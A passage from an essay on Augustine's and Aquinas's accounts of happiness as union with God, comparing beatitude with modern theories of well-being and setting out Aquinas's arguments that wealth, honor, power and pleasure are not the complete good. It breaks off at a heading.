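# Christian accounts of happiness as union with God: Augustine, Aquinas and their bearing on AI

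## What happiness and beatitude mean in this tradition

Christian theologians use the word "beatitude" (Latin *beatitudo*) for happiness in the sense of possessing one's complete good. It is an objective condition, more like health than cheerfulness, so a person in excellent spirits may lack it. Augustine of Hippo and Thomas Aquinas, who did most to shape the idea in Western Christianity, held that people reach complete happiness only in union with God after this life. They thought happiness on earth was real but partial, and that anyone could lose it.

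Augustine (354–430) taught rhetoric before he became a Christian and then a bishop in Roman North Africa. Reading Platonist books convinced him that the highest good is immaterial and never changes. He also held that whatever exists is good to some degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* summarizes his argument that anything that can get worse must have some goodness to lose. He took from the Stoics the demand that happiness be secure. Taylor's *Eudaimonia* (1998) explains that the Stoics thought virtue was enough for a good life, while Aristotle thought a person also needs external goods. The Stoic position is appealing partly because bad luck cannot take virtue away. Augustine agreed that people are not completely happy if they can lose their happiness against their will, but he denied that virtue in this life gives such security. He thought a happy person has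 everything they want and wants nothing wrongly.

Aquinas (about 1225–1274), a Dominican friar, taught theology when Latin scholars had only recently acquired the whole of Aristotle's ethics. He took his framework from Aristotle, who held that actions aim at ends, that happiness is their final end, and that a living thing reaches its good by exercising the powers that belong to its kind. Boethius, a Roman statesman who wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison in the 520s, gave him a definition of happiness as "a state of life made perfect by the aggregate of all good things". Aquinas also followed Augustine, whom he quotes often, in holding that everyone wants happiness and that only God can supply it.

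### Eudaimonia, felicitas, beatitudo

Aristotle's word for happiness was *eudaimonia*. It suggests the favor of the gods or of fortune, and the Greeks used it only for human beings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes. It meant the best human life, so philosophers could agree that everyone should aim at it and still disagree about what that life was.

Aquinas uses two Latin words for happiness, *felicitas* and *beatitudo*. Stenberg (2016), in *Aquinas on Happiness*, finds that he almost always uses *felicitas* for earthly happiness, while *beatitudo* covers both the earthly and the heavenly kind. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas' Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, treats the two words as synonyms. The choice of word matters little, because Aquinas marks the important difference with adjectives. Perfect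 beatitude excludes every evil and leaves nothing to desire, and he places it in the next life, in the direct knowledge of God's essence that theologians call the beatific vision. Imperfect beatitude is the partial happiness people can find on earth in contemplation and virtuous action. The phrase "imperfect beatitude" seems to mean an incomplete complete good, and Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, grants that it is a paradox but defends its use.

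"Happiness" misleads as a translation because English speakers often use it to mean a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes this psychological sense from an older one, in which a happy life is one that goes well for the person leading it. Calling a life happy in the older sense is a value judgment, so two historians could agree about every mood Genghis Khan had and still disagree about whether his life was happy.

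Stenberg objects that the obvious alternative, "blessedness", suggests an exclusively religious way of life, and also something that merely happens to a person. He keeps "happiness", noting that people do say "I thought I was happy then, but now I know I wasn't." Someone who says this need not be correcting a memory of past feelings. Sihvola records that Terence Irwin, Julia Annas and Richard Kraut also translate Aristotle's *eudaimonia* as "happiness".

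### Modern theories of well-being, and the surveys

Philosophers now usually ask what makes a life go well for the person living it, and three answers dominate. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as that of writing a great novel, without your knowing you were attached to it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being cautions against dismissing hedonism this quickly, since hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they believe their activities matter for other reasons.

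On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted it because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are hard to measure and harder to compare between people. Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a powerful desire for itself every morning. An addict would satisfy many desires without seeming any better off. Some theorists therefore count only the desires of a fully informed person. But this version still implies that the life of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician goes well if she spends it counting the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, because she knows all her options and wants that above all.

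Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them. Critics find this elitist. The view also seems to imply that a learned woman is better off for her learning even if she cares nothing for it.

Beatitude comes closest to the objective theories. Aquinas follows Aristotle in thinking that people desire things because they judge them good, so satisfying a desire for something worthless does not make anyone happy. But he also holds that the complete good satisfies desire and that delight always accompanies it. Stenberg therefore reads him as an early "hybrid" theorist, for whom happiness means engaging in good activities and enjoying them. This reading explains why neither the indifferent scholar, who enjoys nothing, nor Stenberg's contented heroin addict, who enjoys the wrong thing, is happy. Stenberg says the reading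 is controversial, and it has to account for passages in which Aquinas treats delight as a result of happiness and not as its essence.

Beatitude is only partly comparable to well-being in modern theories, because those theories cover everyone, including people whose lives go badly, while beatitude belongs only to those who fare especially well. Stenberg concedes that Aquinas takes little interest in why one unhappy person is better off than another.

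Survey researchers mostly measure life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of how well their life is going. In the best-known measure, the Cantril ladder, respondents picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and say where they stand. According to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026), the Gallup World Poll typically reaches more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries each year, and the published scores are three-year averages. Close to 90% of OECD member states now collect life-satisfaction data. OECD (2025) guidelines also list the Greek term "eudaimonia" as a component of subjective well-being, alongside life evaluation and affect.

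The results of happiness studies depend on what researchers measure. Stenberg cites older figures that rank the United States 14th in the world for satisfaction and 57th for felt experience. Satisfaction ratings also depend on the standards people use to judge their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis because he now values gratitude and fortitude, even though he thinks he is worse off.

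A researcher can use the Cantril ladder to track attitudes without making any claim about anyone's complete good. The disagreement with Aquinas begins when someone adds such a claim. The World Happiness Report does this when it says that health, wealth and relationships are good because they help us to feel good. Aquinas reverses the explanation, holding that people feel delight because they have something good.

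### The argument for one last end

Aquinas's main treatment of happiness opens the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, in the volume scholars cite as I-II. He divides the work into questions and the questions into articles. Every article has the same form, which comes from classroom disputation. It begins with a yes-or-no question, such as whether one person can have several last ends. Objections follow, usually three, and they normally argue for the answer Aquinas will reject. "On the contrary" introduces a short counter-argument, often a line from scripture, Augustine or Aristotle. "I answer that" opens Aquinas's own argument, and replies to the objections close the article.

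Anyone who quotes a sentence from the objections may attribute to Aquinas a view he opposes. Boethius's definition of happiness, for example, appears in an objection arguing that happiness consists in wealth because money can obtain everything. Aquinas does not dispute the definition, but replies that money cannot buy wisdom.

The case for a last end, meaning the thing for whose sake a person seeks everything else, starts from action. A man who scratches his beard while thinking about something else has done something, but Aquinas does not count it as a human act in the strict sense because it involved no deliberation. Deliberate acts come from the will, which always seeks something that looks good to the person, so every deliberate act aims at an end. That end may in fact be bad, as when a thief takes money because having it seems good to him.

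Ends also form chains, in which we want one thing for the sake of another. Alfred Freddoso, in notes on the *Treatise on Beatitude*, gives the example of a vacation. In the order of intention the vacation comes first, because wanting it motivates the other steps. In the order of execution it comes last, after the saving and the booking. Aquinas argues that neither order can go back forever. If nothing came first in intention, nothing would move the person to want the rest, and if nothing came first in execution, nobody could begin. He therefore rules out an endless chain in which we want each thing only for the sake of the next. He does allow endless series whose members do not depend on one another in this way, such as willing something, willing to will it, and so on.

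Aquinas then argues that a person can have only one last end at a time. Everything desires its own perfection, so a last end must satisfy desire so fully that nothing remains to want. Two separate goods cannot both do this, since a person who still needs the second is not fully satisfied by the first. He also argues that nature tends to one thing only, and that the unity of everything the will can desire requires a single first principle. Both of these further arguments rely on Aristotelian assumptions that a modern reader may not share, and his conclusion depends mostly on the argument from completeness.

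If Aquinas is right, people want everything they want for the sake of the last end. This includes joking, because it gives the joker pleasure or rest. People need not think of the last end each time they want something, just as a traveler need not think of the destination at every step.

### Do all the chains stop at one place?

Even if every chain of ends stops somewhere, it does not follow that they all stop at the same place, just as every road may end in a town without all roads ending in the same town. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe criticized Aristotle's proof of a final end, though she accepted that some chains of reasons must exist if people act intentionally. Philosophers have since named this mistaken inference after her.

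Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas argues quite so crudely. Finnis points out that Aristotle says only that if there is some one end for which we want all the others, it will be the highest good. Aquinas gives the two claims separate articles, and Freddoso reads the article on chains as proving only that each act has some last end. The case for a single last end then rests on the argument from completeness, which shows that nobody can have two complete goods but not that everybody wants a complete good. A woman may love her children, her garden and her chess, each for its own sake, without aiming at a larger good that includes all three.

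Thomists reply that she has one all the same, at least in outline. Finnis argues that she can ask of any good, or any set of goods, whether having it would be fully satisfactory, and that to ask this she must already have some idea of a good that leaves nothing out. In *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*, MacDonald (1991) distinguishes a weak ultimate end, which a person wants for itself, from a strong one, which would satisfy all of that person's rational desires. A strong ultimate end can combine several goods, so the woman can love her children for their own sake and also as part of living well. Aquinas leaves room for this. He says that philosophers who placed the last end in pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature and virtue together were treating the four as one combined good.

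The reply keeps the argument valid by weakening its conclusion. A last end in this sense is whatever would satisfy a person completely, and someone can admit to wanting that without committing themselves to God, or to any single thing. MacDonald also limits the claim to fully rational people, who have put their aims in order. *A single ultimate end only for "fully rational" agents?* (2001), a critique of his reading, questions that limit, and Aquinas was certainly writing about muddled people too. The woman's ability to ask Finnis's question also doesn't prove that she gardens for the sake of an answer to it. She does have a standard for judging the goods she pursues, and Aquinas needs little more than that when he goes on to ask whether wealth, honor, power or pleasure could be anyone's complete good.

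Many readers call Aquinas's theory egoist because it makes a person's own perfection the last end. Freddoso thinks the label is misleading, since Aquinas later says that human fulfillment requires loving God more than oneself and one's neighbor as oneself.

### Object and attainment

Aquinas says that everyone wants their own fulfillment but people disagree about where to find it, with some looking to riches and others to pleasure. The Cantril ladder has a similar structure, because respondents decide for themselves what the best possible life at the top would be. Aquinas, however, thinks people can get this wrong. He observes that everyone likes sweetness, though some prefer wine and others honey, and that the best of sweet things is the one that the person with the best taste most enjoys. In the same way, the most complete good is the one that a person with well-disposed affections wants.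 This raises the problem of who decides whose affections are well disposed, and Freddoso accepts that moral inquiry succeeds only so far as the inquirer's own affections are already in reasonable order. The reasoning would be circular if Aquinas relied on this standard alone, but he also examines the candidates for this good one by one and argues that most of them could not satisfy anybody.

Aquinas distinguishes the object that makes someone happy from the attainment of that object, and "happiness" in the strict sense means the attainment. A thirsty hiker, for example, can truthfully say that she wants "the water" or that she wants "to drink". The water exists whether or not she finds it, while drinking is something she does. Aquinas's own example is a miser, whose end is money in one sense and the possession of money in another.

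Aquinas calls God the last end of human beings in the sense that God is the object they tend toward, and in that sense God is also the last end of stones and horses. Only rational creatures attain this end by knowing and loving God. Other things share in God's likeness by existing, living or having some kind of knowledge, and Aquinas does not call that happiness. He can therefore hold that God is what makes people happy, while their happiness takes place in them. A person can also miss happiness either by seeking the wrong object or by failing to attain the right one, just as a thirsty hiker may drink seawater or stand beside a well with no bucket.

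## Augustine on ordered and disordered love

Aquinas thought people could miss happiness by seeking the wrong thing or by failing to get the right one. Augustine had drawn a similar distinction more than eight centuries earlier. In *On the Trinity (Book XIII)*, he defines a happy person as someone who has everything they want and wants nothing wrongly. He reaches this definition by looking for something that everybody wants. He recalls a comic actor who promised to tell a theater audience what they all wanted, then said it was to buy cheap and sell dear. The crowd loved it, but Augustine thinks the actor was wrong. He knew of a man who paid full price for a manuscript he could have had for very little, because the seller didn't know what it was worth. If the actor had said that they all wanted to be happy, nobody could have found an exception.

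People still disagree about what happiness is. One way around the disagreement is to say that happiness means living as you please, whatever that happens to involve. Augustine takes his reply from Cicero, who said that wanting what you should not want is itself wretched, and more so than failing to get what you want. Augustine adds that people who get what they wrongly want are more wretched still. This is why the definition needs its second half, and the two halves produce four cases:

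| | Gets what they want | Does not get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants well** | Happy | Not yet happy, but close |
| **Wants badly** | Most wretched | Wretched, but less so |

Preference satisfaction, in its simple form, keeps only the first half of Augustine's definition of happiness, so it counts anyone who gets what he wants as doing well. If a man wants to ruin a rival and succeeds, the simple view holds that his life goes better, whereas Augustine thinks he would have been less wretched if he had failed. In Letter 130 he adds that a man with a depraved will is more miserable the more easily he can carry it out. Someone who wants well and fails at least has a good will, which Augustine considers no small thing. Prosper of Aquitaine, a younger admirer who condensed Augustine's works into short sayings, included in his *Liber sententiarum* the saying that an upright will that misses its aim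 is nearer to happiness than a crooked will that succeeds.

A preference theorist can answer that the man who ruins his rival has become a worse person without becoming worse off. Augustine has to deny that this is possible. He treats the state of a person's will as part of that person's own good, much as health is, so a bad will harms its owner even when everyone praises him. He hardly argues for this in *On the Trinity*. He asks who could be so blind as to call such a man happy, and a reader who does not share the intuition will find little reason there to adopt it.

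His mother Monica had given the same answer decades earlier. *On the Happy Life*, his first surviving work, is a dialogue set at a country house soon after his conversion. Augustine asks whether everyone who has what they want is happy. Monica replies that people who want and have good things are happy, but those who want bad things are wretched even if they get them. He tells her she has captured the citadel of philosophy. Cohoe, in *What Does the Happy Life Require?*, points to a later exchange in which Monica says that a man with every material good would owe his happiness to the moderation of his mind, not his possessions.

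You can also have everything you want by wanting less. The playwright Terence advised people who cannot have what they want to want what they can have. Cohoe shows that Augustine quotes this line with approval in *On the Happy Life*. In *On the Trinity*, Augustine calls it good advice for a miserable man, who would otherwise be more miserable, but says it does not describe a happy one. By then he had concluded that nobody in this life has both halves of happiness. His change of mind also matters for preference satisfaction, because a prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave his cell satisfies more of his preferences than one who still hopes to get out.

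Augustine finds it strange that people who cannot both get what they want and want well usually choose to get what they want. Later in the same book of *On the Trinity*, he recommends the opposite choice. He says people should first seek power over their own vices and wait patiently for the other things they rightly want, such as immortality. In an earlier work, *Of the Morals of the Catholic Church*, he also mentions a failure that the four cases leave out, having a perfect good without loving it.

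### Use, enjoyment and the order of love

Augustine thought everything that exists is good to some degree, so people mostly go wrong by loving good things too much, too little or in the wrong way. In *On Christian Doctrine (Book I)*, part of a handbook on interpreting scripture that he began in the 390s, he distinguishes enjoyment (*frui*) from use (*uti*). Enjoying a thing means resting in it with satisfaction for its own sake, while using it means employing it to get something else that one rightly wants.

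Augustine illustrates the difference between enjoying and using with travelers who are unhappy abroad and want to go home. They need a ship or a carriage to get there, but the scenery and the motion please them so much that they stop wanting to arrive. Their mistake is to treat part of the journey as the destination, though nothing is wrong with the scenery itself. Augustine concludes that people should enjoy only God and use the world to reach God.

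This is less bleak than it sounds, because Augustine does not use "enjoyment" to mean pleasure. He says in the same book that anything we love naturally delights us when it is near. A traveler can like the view as long as she does not expect it to make her completely happy.

Ordered love means loving each thing as much as it deserves. A just person judges things without prejudice and loves them accordingly, loving God more than themselves and another person more than their own body. Augustine ranked another person above one's own body because a person can share in the enjoyment of God, while a body can do so only through its soul. A person's choices show the order of their loves. Even a miser spends money on bread, because he loves his health more than his coins. Augustine included the appetite for knowledge, which he called curiosity, among the loves that can become disordered.

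Not everything we use deserves love. Augustine says the martyrs used their persecutors' wickedness to win God's favor but did not love it. He also holds that we should love all people equally. Since nobody can help everyone, we should help those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to us. He compares this to choosing people by lottery, though few parents would describe their children that way.

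### Love as a weight

In the last book of the *Confessions*, Augustine explains why love matters so much to him by comparing it to weight. In the physics of his day, a body's weight moves it toward its proper place. Fire rises, stones fall, and oil poured under water floats to the top. Things out of their place are restless until they reach it. "My weight is my love," he writes, and love carries him wherever he goes. The comparison also helps explain the famous sentence at the start of the work, that our heart is restless until it rests in God. Ward (2024), in *Desire*, finds that Augustine's whole vocabulary of wanting lies between restlessness and rest.

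Augustine describes desire as love that does not yet have its object, and joy as love that does. He does not think we can love something wholly unknown to us, so even a new desire must start from some idea of a good. In *Desire and the Ethics of Advertising*, Fuller (2016) discusses Augustine's example of someone who wants to learn a language. The learner doesn't know the language yet but can already see that knowing it would be good. Fuller argues that many advertisements work this way, by presenting a vision of a better life that includes the product, such as a Volkswagen.

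Restlessness is weaker evidence for God than Augustine's readers sometimes suppose. People do go on wanting after they get what they wanted, but God is not the only possible explanation. The theologian Ward describes the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who identify a "seeking" system that drives animals to search for whatever they need to survive. Ward welcomes their work as enriching the Christian account. A skeptic could equally say that animals that were never satisfied for long left more offspring, and that nothing exists that would satisfy them. Augustine's comparison with weight assumes that everything has a proper place, which the skeptic doubts.

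Some of Augustine's admirers doubt that God satisfies desire in any simple way. Jameson, in *Erotic Absence and Sacramental Hope*, describes how Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, denies that God is one more object that could fill a gap in us. Williams thinks that knowing the truth always means knowing that we are incomplete. That fits what Augustine says about life on earth, but less well with *On the Trinity*, where he promises that in the life to come people will have everything they love and long for nothing they lack.

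### How a choice becomes a necessity

Unlike a stone, which cannot change its weight, people can change what they love, but Augustine found this very hard. Book VIII of the *Confessions* describes him in his early thirties, when he was a professor of rhetoric in Milan who no longer doubted Christianity but could not bring himself to give up sex. He felt bound by his own will. It had turned the wrong way and produced a craving, which became a habit when he gave in to it. Because he did not resist the habit, he came to feel it as a necessity.

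The process can start with something trivial. As a girl, Monica took a sip out of mischief whenever she fetched the household's wine, and she drank a little more each day until she was drinking whole cups. Giving in is easier when the opportunity keeps coming up, as it did for her at the cask and does for users of a recommender system. A habit that feels like necessity can sometimes be broken by a single insult, as hers was when a slave girl called her a drunkard in a quarrel.

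Augustine could not easily break his own habit. He could move his hand just by willing it, but he could not make himself will the change he had decided on. He prayed for chastity, but not yet. The Manichees, a religious sect he had belonged to for years, explained such conflicts by saying that each person has two natures, one good and one evil. Augustine replied that people also hesitate between two bad acts, such as killing a man by poison or by the sword, and nobody thinks they have a separate evil nature for each. He concluded that a single person wills both things, but neither completely.

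Translators usually render Augustine's word *voluntas* as "will", which suggests a decision. Ward notes that it also covers desires a person has not chosen, and this makes the divided will less paradoxical. A man may decide to leave a way of life while still mostly wanting to stay in it.

If Augustine's own consent had built the habit, he could fairly blame himself for it even after he could no longer break it, as we blame a drunk driver who cannot steer. But in *On Christian Doctrine* he says the bondage of habit comes partly from our first parents, so that nobody begins with desires in good order. This makes it harder to judge how responsible any one person is. It also explains why he thought resolve was not enough and credited his conversion to grace, God's free help.

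### The two cities

The *City of God*, which Augustine began after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, extends the account from individuals to societies. In Book XIV he writes that love of self, to the point of contempt for God, made the earthly city, and love of God, to the point of contempt for self, made the heavenly one. The rulers of the earthly city come to be dominated by their own desire to dominate others, while in the heavenly city rulers and subjects serve one another. Members of the two cities live side by side, and no one can reliably sort them before the last judgment, so the cities are not the same as the state and the Church.

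"Contempt for self" is hard to reconcile with the command to love your neighbor as yourself, which assumes that people love themselves. In *On Christian Doctrine* Augustine says that nobody needs to be told to love themselves, since even animals do. The self-love that builds the earthly city is different, because it belongs to a person who refuses to obey God but wants other people, who are their equals by nature, to obey them. Augustine says that this self-love is better called hatred, because it harms the person who has it.

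Later in the *City of God*, Augustine defines a people as a group of rational beings united by agreement about what they love, so we can learn what a people is like by looking at what it loves. This definition lets him call Rome a real commonwealth while criticizing its love of glory. It also makes disordered love a public matter, since citizens who share a love can reinforce it in one another.

### Is the neighbor only a means?

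If people should enjoy only God and use everything else, they should apparently use one another. Augustine sees this problem and at first accepts the conclusion. In *On Christian Doctrine*, he asks whether we should love a person for their own sake, which would be enjoyment, or for the sake of something else, which would be use. He chooses the second, with the qualification "it seems to me." His example doesn't make this view easier to accept. He writes that a man who adores an actor is fond of the actor's other admirers for the actor's sake and not for their own.

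Modern readers tend to recoil from the idea of "using" one's neighbor, since most have absorbed Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. *The Fruit of Charity* (1996) records the charge that Augustine makes the neighbor a tool for one's own salvation. O'Donovan gave this charge its most influential form in *Usus and fruitio in Augustine* (1982). He thought that applying the distinction between use and enjoyment to people was an early misstep, which Augustine sensibly dropped. The argument continues, and *The Politics of Usufruct* (2025) extends it to politics and the natural world.

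Several replies concern the meaning of "use". The Theopolis Institute's *Uti and Frui* (2013) quotes the theologian Matthew Levering, who says the word means rightly ordered love, not manipulation. Augustine's own book provides good evidence for this reading. He says there that God uses us, and because God needs nothing, this use can only be for our benefit. The reply clears Augustine of recommending exploitation, but it does not settle why we should care about the neighbor, because someone can work hard for another person's good for the sake of something else.

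In *Resisting Idolatry and Instrumentalisation in Loving the Neighbour*, Stewart-Kroeker defends the image of the journey, which O'Donovan had blamed for the trouble. For Augustine, Christ is both the road and the home it leads to, so the road is not just something to leave behind. She argues that love of neighbor on earth continues in heaven, which keeps the neighbor from becoming either an idol or an instrument.

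Augustine knew from experience the danger of making an idol of someone. When a close friend died young, Augustine was so desolate that everything he looked at seemed to be death. Looking back in the *Confessions*, he thought he had loved his mortal friend as though that friend would never die. According to Jameson, Williams takes this as the key to the distinction. Someone who expects another person to complete them demands something nobody can give, and so fails to see who that person is.

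Augustine did change his wording. In Book IX of *On the Trinity* he says that we should enjoy our equals, though in God, and in the *City of God* he describes heavenly peace as the enjoyment of God and of one another in God. O'Donovan is right that this sounds better, but calling the earlier wording a "misstep" makes the change seem more abrupt than it was. Augustine had already ended his discussion in the first book of *On Christian Doctrine* by saying that all who enjoy God should enjoy one another in him. Harrison, in *Doxology and loving knowledge in Augustine's De doctrina christiana Book 1*, thinks the categories of use and enjoyment never suited what Augustine wanted to say, and that the commands to love God and neighbor transform these categories as the book goes on.

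His original argument has a weak premise. He assumes that if we love something for its own sake, our happiness must consist in enjoying it, and he rightly denies that our happiness can consist in enjoying a mortal. But a woman can love her brother for his own sake without expecting him to make her completely happy. MacDonald's distinction between weak and strong ultimate ends allows for this. Augustine needed only to claim that no human being is our complete good, and "enjoying one another in God" comes close to this claim. He would still insist that the brother's worth comes from God, but that need not make the brother a means to anything.

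The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that Augustinian love treats worldly loss and injustice as unimportant. Cohoe replies that this describes the young Augustine, who wrote that the just person is not saddened by anyone's death. Later, Augustine thought Christians should mourn with those who mourn and try to relieve their distress.

### Who decides which loves are disordered?

Sometimes people can judge for themselves that their loves are out of order. Augustine in Milan needed no critic to tell him so, because he already preferred the life he was failing to choose. In *On Christian Doctrine* he describes people whom habit drives toward things they themselves admit are less valuable. Monica, too, agreed with the servant who called her a drunkard.

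A contented person who loves glory above everything and regrets nothing is a harder case for Augustine. To show that this love is disordered, he has to appeal to an order that holds whatever anyone thinks, in which what never changes ranks above what can be lost. He compares anyone who fails to see this to a blind man in sunlight, but that is not an argument, and a reader who thinks cherry blossom is lovelier for being brief will not accept the ranking.

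Augustine once opposed coercing the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa, but as a bishop he came to support imperial penalties against them. He did so partly because he believed that many Donatists stayed in their church only out of custom and that fear would free them from it. The theory that people can be content and still love wrongly makes it easier to justify correcting them by force, though it is not a sufficient justification by itself.

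An ideal-preference theory counts only what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. It seems to avoid the problem because it makes each person their own judge. A defender could try to fit Augustine's whole account into the theory by arguing that if God is the highest good, anyone who knew all the facts would want God most, and that disordered love is a preference people would lose if they were fully informed.

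The two accounts might then agree about every case but for different reasons. The ideal-preference theorist says that union with God is good for people because they would want it under ideal conditions, while Augustine says that they would want it because it is good. He also doubts that information is enough. By his own account, he had all the information he needed in Milan and still wanted something else. The theorist can reply that Augustine was not thinking clearly, or that an ideal version of him would have had no bad habits. But if the ideal version must have good habits as well as true beliefs, the theorist has to say which habits are good, and so needs Augustine's second condition after all. If the theory requires only true beliefs and consistent wants, Augustine would reject its verdict whenever a well-informed person calmly prefers something worthless, as Rawls's mathematician does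 in counting blades of grass.

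## Why wealth, honor, fame, power and pleasure are not happiness

Augustine could only appeal to his ranking of goods when answering a contented man who loves glory above everything. Aquinas gives a fuller answer in question 2 of the *Summa*'s treatment of happiness, where he takes the usual candidates for the complete good one at a time and argues that each is the wrong kind of thing. The question, titled *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In* in Freddoso's translation, has eight articles, on wealth, honor, fame, power, the body, pleasure, the soul and finally any created good.

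Most of the list comes from Boethius. In the third book of *The Consolation of Philosophy*, a woman called Philosophy gets him to agree that wealth does not make people independent, high office does not make them respected, and kingship does not make them powerful. She tests whether such goods can "fulfil their promises". Boethius also points out that chasing them does harm, since a man who wants money must take it from whoever has it, an office-seeker has to beg, and a ruler lives among plotters.

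Aquinas quotes Boethius's *Consolation* against wealth, fame, power and pleasure. But while Boethius dwells on how these goods disappoint people, Aquinas usually argues from what each good is, so his conclusions should hold even for a rich man whom money has never disappointed.

### Wealth and the appetite for more

Following Aristotle, Aquinas divides wealth into two kinds. Natural wealth, such as food, drink, clothing, housing and transport, meets bodily needs. Artificial wealth is money, which people invented to make trade easier. We want natural wealth to keep ourselves alive and well, so it cannot be our last end. We want money to buy natural wealth, so money is even further from being our last end.

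Aquinas accepts that a man can make money his last end, as a miser seems to do when he prefers his coins to anything they could buy. But he thinks such a man is mistaken about what money is. J. Budziszewski's *Commentary on Thomas Aquinas's Treatise on Happiness and Ultimate Purpose* (2020) suggests that the mistake is so common because other strong motives reinforce the desire for riches, including the fear of not having enough, the wish for status, the love of power and sensuality. If that is right, many people who seem to want money for itself want something else they expect it to bring.

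In the article on wealth, Aquinas considers the objection that money must be the highest good because the desire for money, like the desire for the highest good, never ends. He replies that the two desires are endless for opposite reasons. Hunger stops when a person has had enough, but the appetite for money serves cravings that have no limit. People see how little money or any other temporal good can do for them only once they have it, and then they think less of it and want something else. With the highest good, he says, people who possess it more fully know it better, and so love it more.

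This creates a puzzle, because a good that people want more the more they have of it seems unable to bring desire to rest. The philosopher Michael Augros, in *In Defense of God's Power to Satisfy the Human Heart*, addresses it by quoting Aquinas's commentary on John's Gospel. Aquinas explains that people on earth know spiritual goods imperfectly, so having a little of them makes people thirst to have them completely. The blessed in heaven have them completely and never thirst again.

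Aquinas claims that people come to despise temporal goods, and Wang (2007), in *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God*, stresses that he means all such goods, not just shoddy ones. This goes too far as a description of how people feel. A couple may love each other more after forty years of marriage because they know each other better, and a cellist may come to love Bach more for the same reason. Aquinas can answer that the couple and the cellist still want other things. That is true, but it means his case depends on what these goods lack, whether or not people come to despise them.

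### Honor, fame and power

People honor someone for an excellence they believe that person has, so Aquinas concludes that honor is a sign of excellence and cannot supply it, just as a medal cannot make a soldier brave. He adds Aristotle's remark that honor is in the people who give it, whereas happiness must be in the happy person. He also observes that people especially want the wise to honor them, because the judgment of the wise lets them believe they are excellent. Aristotle had called honor the reward of virtue, but Aquinas explains that people honor the virtuous because they have nothing greater to give, and that someone who acted well in order to be honored would be acting from ambition rather than virtue.

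Aquinas defines fame, or glory, as "clear knowledge accompanied by praise", a definition he credits to Ambrose, though it is Augustine's. Human knowledge depends on the thing known. If other people know that a woman is happy, she must already be happy, so their knowledge cannot cause her happiness. Other people's opinions may also be wrong. Boethius thought that people who hear false praise of themselves ought to blush, and Aquinas adds that a false rumor can easily destroy a reputation. He makes an exception for God, whose knowledge causes the things he knows, so a person's happiness does depend on being known and approved by God. A reader can accept the argument against human fame without accepting this theology.

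Aquinas argues that happiness cannot consist in power because power is a principle, meaning a starting point of action, while happiness is an end. People can also use power well or badly. A governor, for example, can use his authority to build a hospital or to rob it. Any happiness connected with power, Aquinas says, would lie in using it well, which takes virtue. One objection holds that people flee servitude above all things, so they must most want its opposite, power. Aquinas replies that they avoid servitude because it stops them from using power well.

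### Four arguments against all external goods

At the end of the article on power, Aquinas gives four arguments that apply to wealth, honor, fame and power alike. Each one names a feature of happiness that these goods lack:

| Happiness | Wealth, honor, fame and power |
|---|---|
| Excludes every evil | Bad people have them as well as good people |
| Leaves a person lacking no necessary good | A person can have them and still lack wisdom or health |
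| Never harms anyone | They sometimes harm their owners |
| Comes from principles within a person | They come from outside, and often by luck |

It is hard to deny that someone rich or famous may still be foolish or ill, and this argument requires only that happiness be complete. The argument that bad people can have these goods too rests on a stronger assumption, that a bad person cannot be happy. Augustine asserted this, with little argument, about the man who ruins his rival.

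The argument from harm applies to more than external goods. Aristotle remarked that courage has ruined some people, as wealth has ruined others, so by this test brave action on earth is not complete happiness either. Aquinas could accept this conclusion, because he thinks no happiness on earth is complete.

An inner inclination can be for something outside us, as hunger is for bread, and Aquinas later says that what makes people happy lies outside them. His point about luck may be only that chance should not decide whether human beings reach the goal their nature is made for.

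### The body, pleasure and the soul

Aquinas argues that if happiness lay in bodily goods, many animals would be happier than we are, since elephants live longer than people, lions are stronger and deer are faster. His main argument compares a person to a ship. A captain does not sail just to keep the ship afloat, because the ship is for going somewhere, and likewise a person's survival is not the final purpose of reason and will. Someone could object that a ship need not be for going anywhere, since people live contentedly on houseboats. Aquinas answers that human beings are obviously for something beyond themselves because they are not the highest good, but this comes close to assuming what he wants to prove. He also argues that even if survival were the goal, bodily goods would not be enough, because the body exists for the soul, which does not depend on the body to exist.

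A more modest argument would support much of the same conclusion. People usually want health so that they can do other things, and a man who devoted his whole life to staying alive would still need to explain what he wanted to live for.

Aquinas denies that happiness is pleasure, though pleasure has a stronger claim than the other goods because we don't want it as a means to something further. As Aristotle said, it is ridiculous to ask people why they want it. But we take delight in having something that suits us, whether we have it now, hope for it or remember it. Aquinas concludes that delight follows from happiness without being part of its essence, as the ability to laugh follows from being human. He ranks bodily pleasure lower still, because the senses grasp only particular things while the intellect can grasp what is universal. Boethius had argued that if pleasures could make people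 happy, we would have to call cattle happy too.

The article on the soul would apply to anyone who thinks the purpose of life is self-development. Aquinas says that the soul begins with abilities it has not yet used, such as the ability to know and the ability to become virtuous. Whatever is incomplete exists for the sake of what completes it, so the soul cannot be its own last end. The soul attains happiness, but the object of that happiness lies outside it. On this view, a mathematician develops her mind by attending to mathematics, and could not do so by attending only to her own development.

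This article opens with a counter-argument from Augustine, who claims that we should love human beings only for God's sake. The claim is open to serious objection, but Aquinas's own reasoning does not depend on it.

### The universal good

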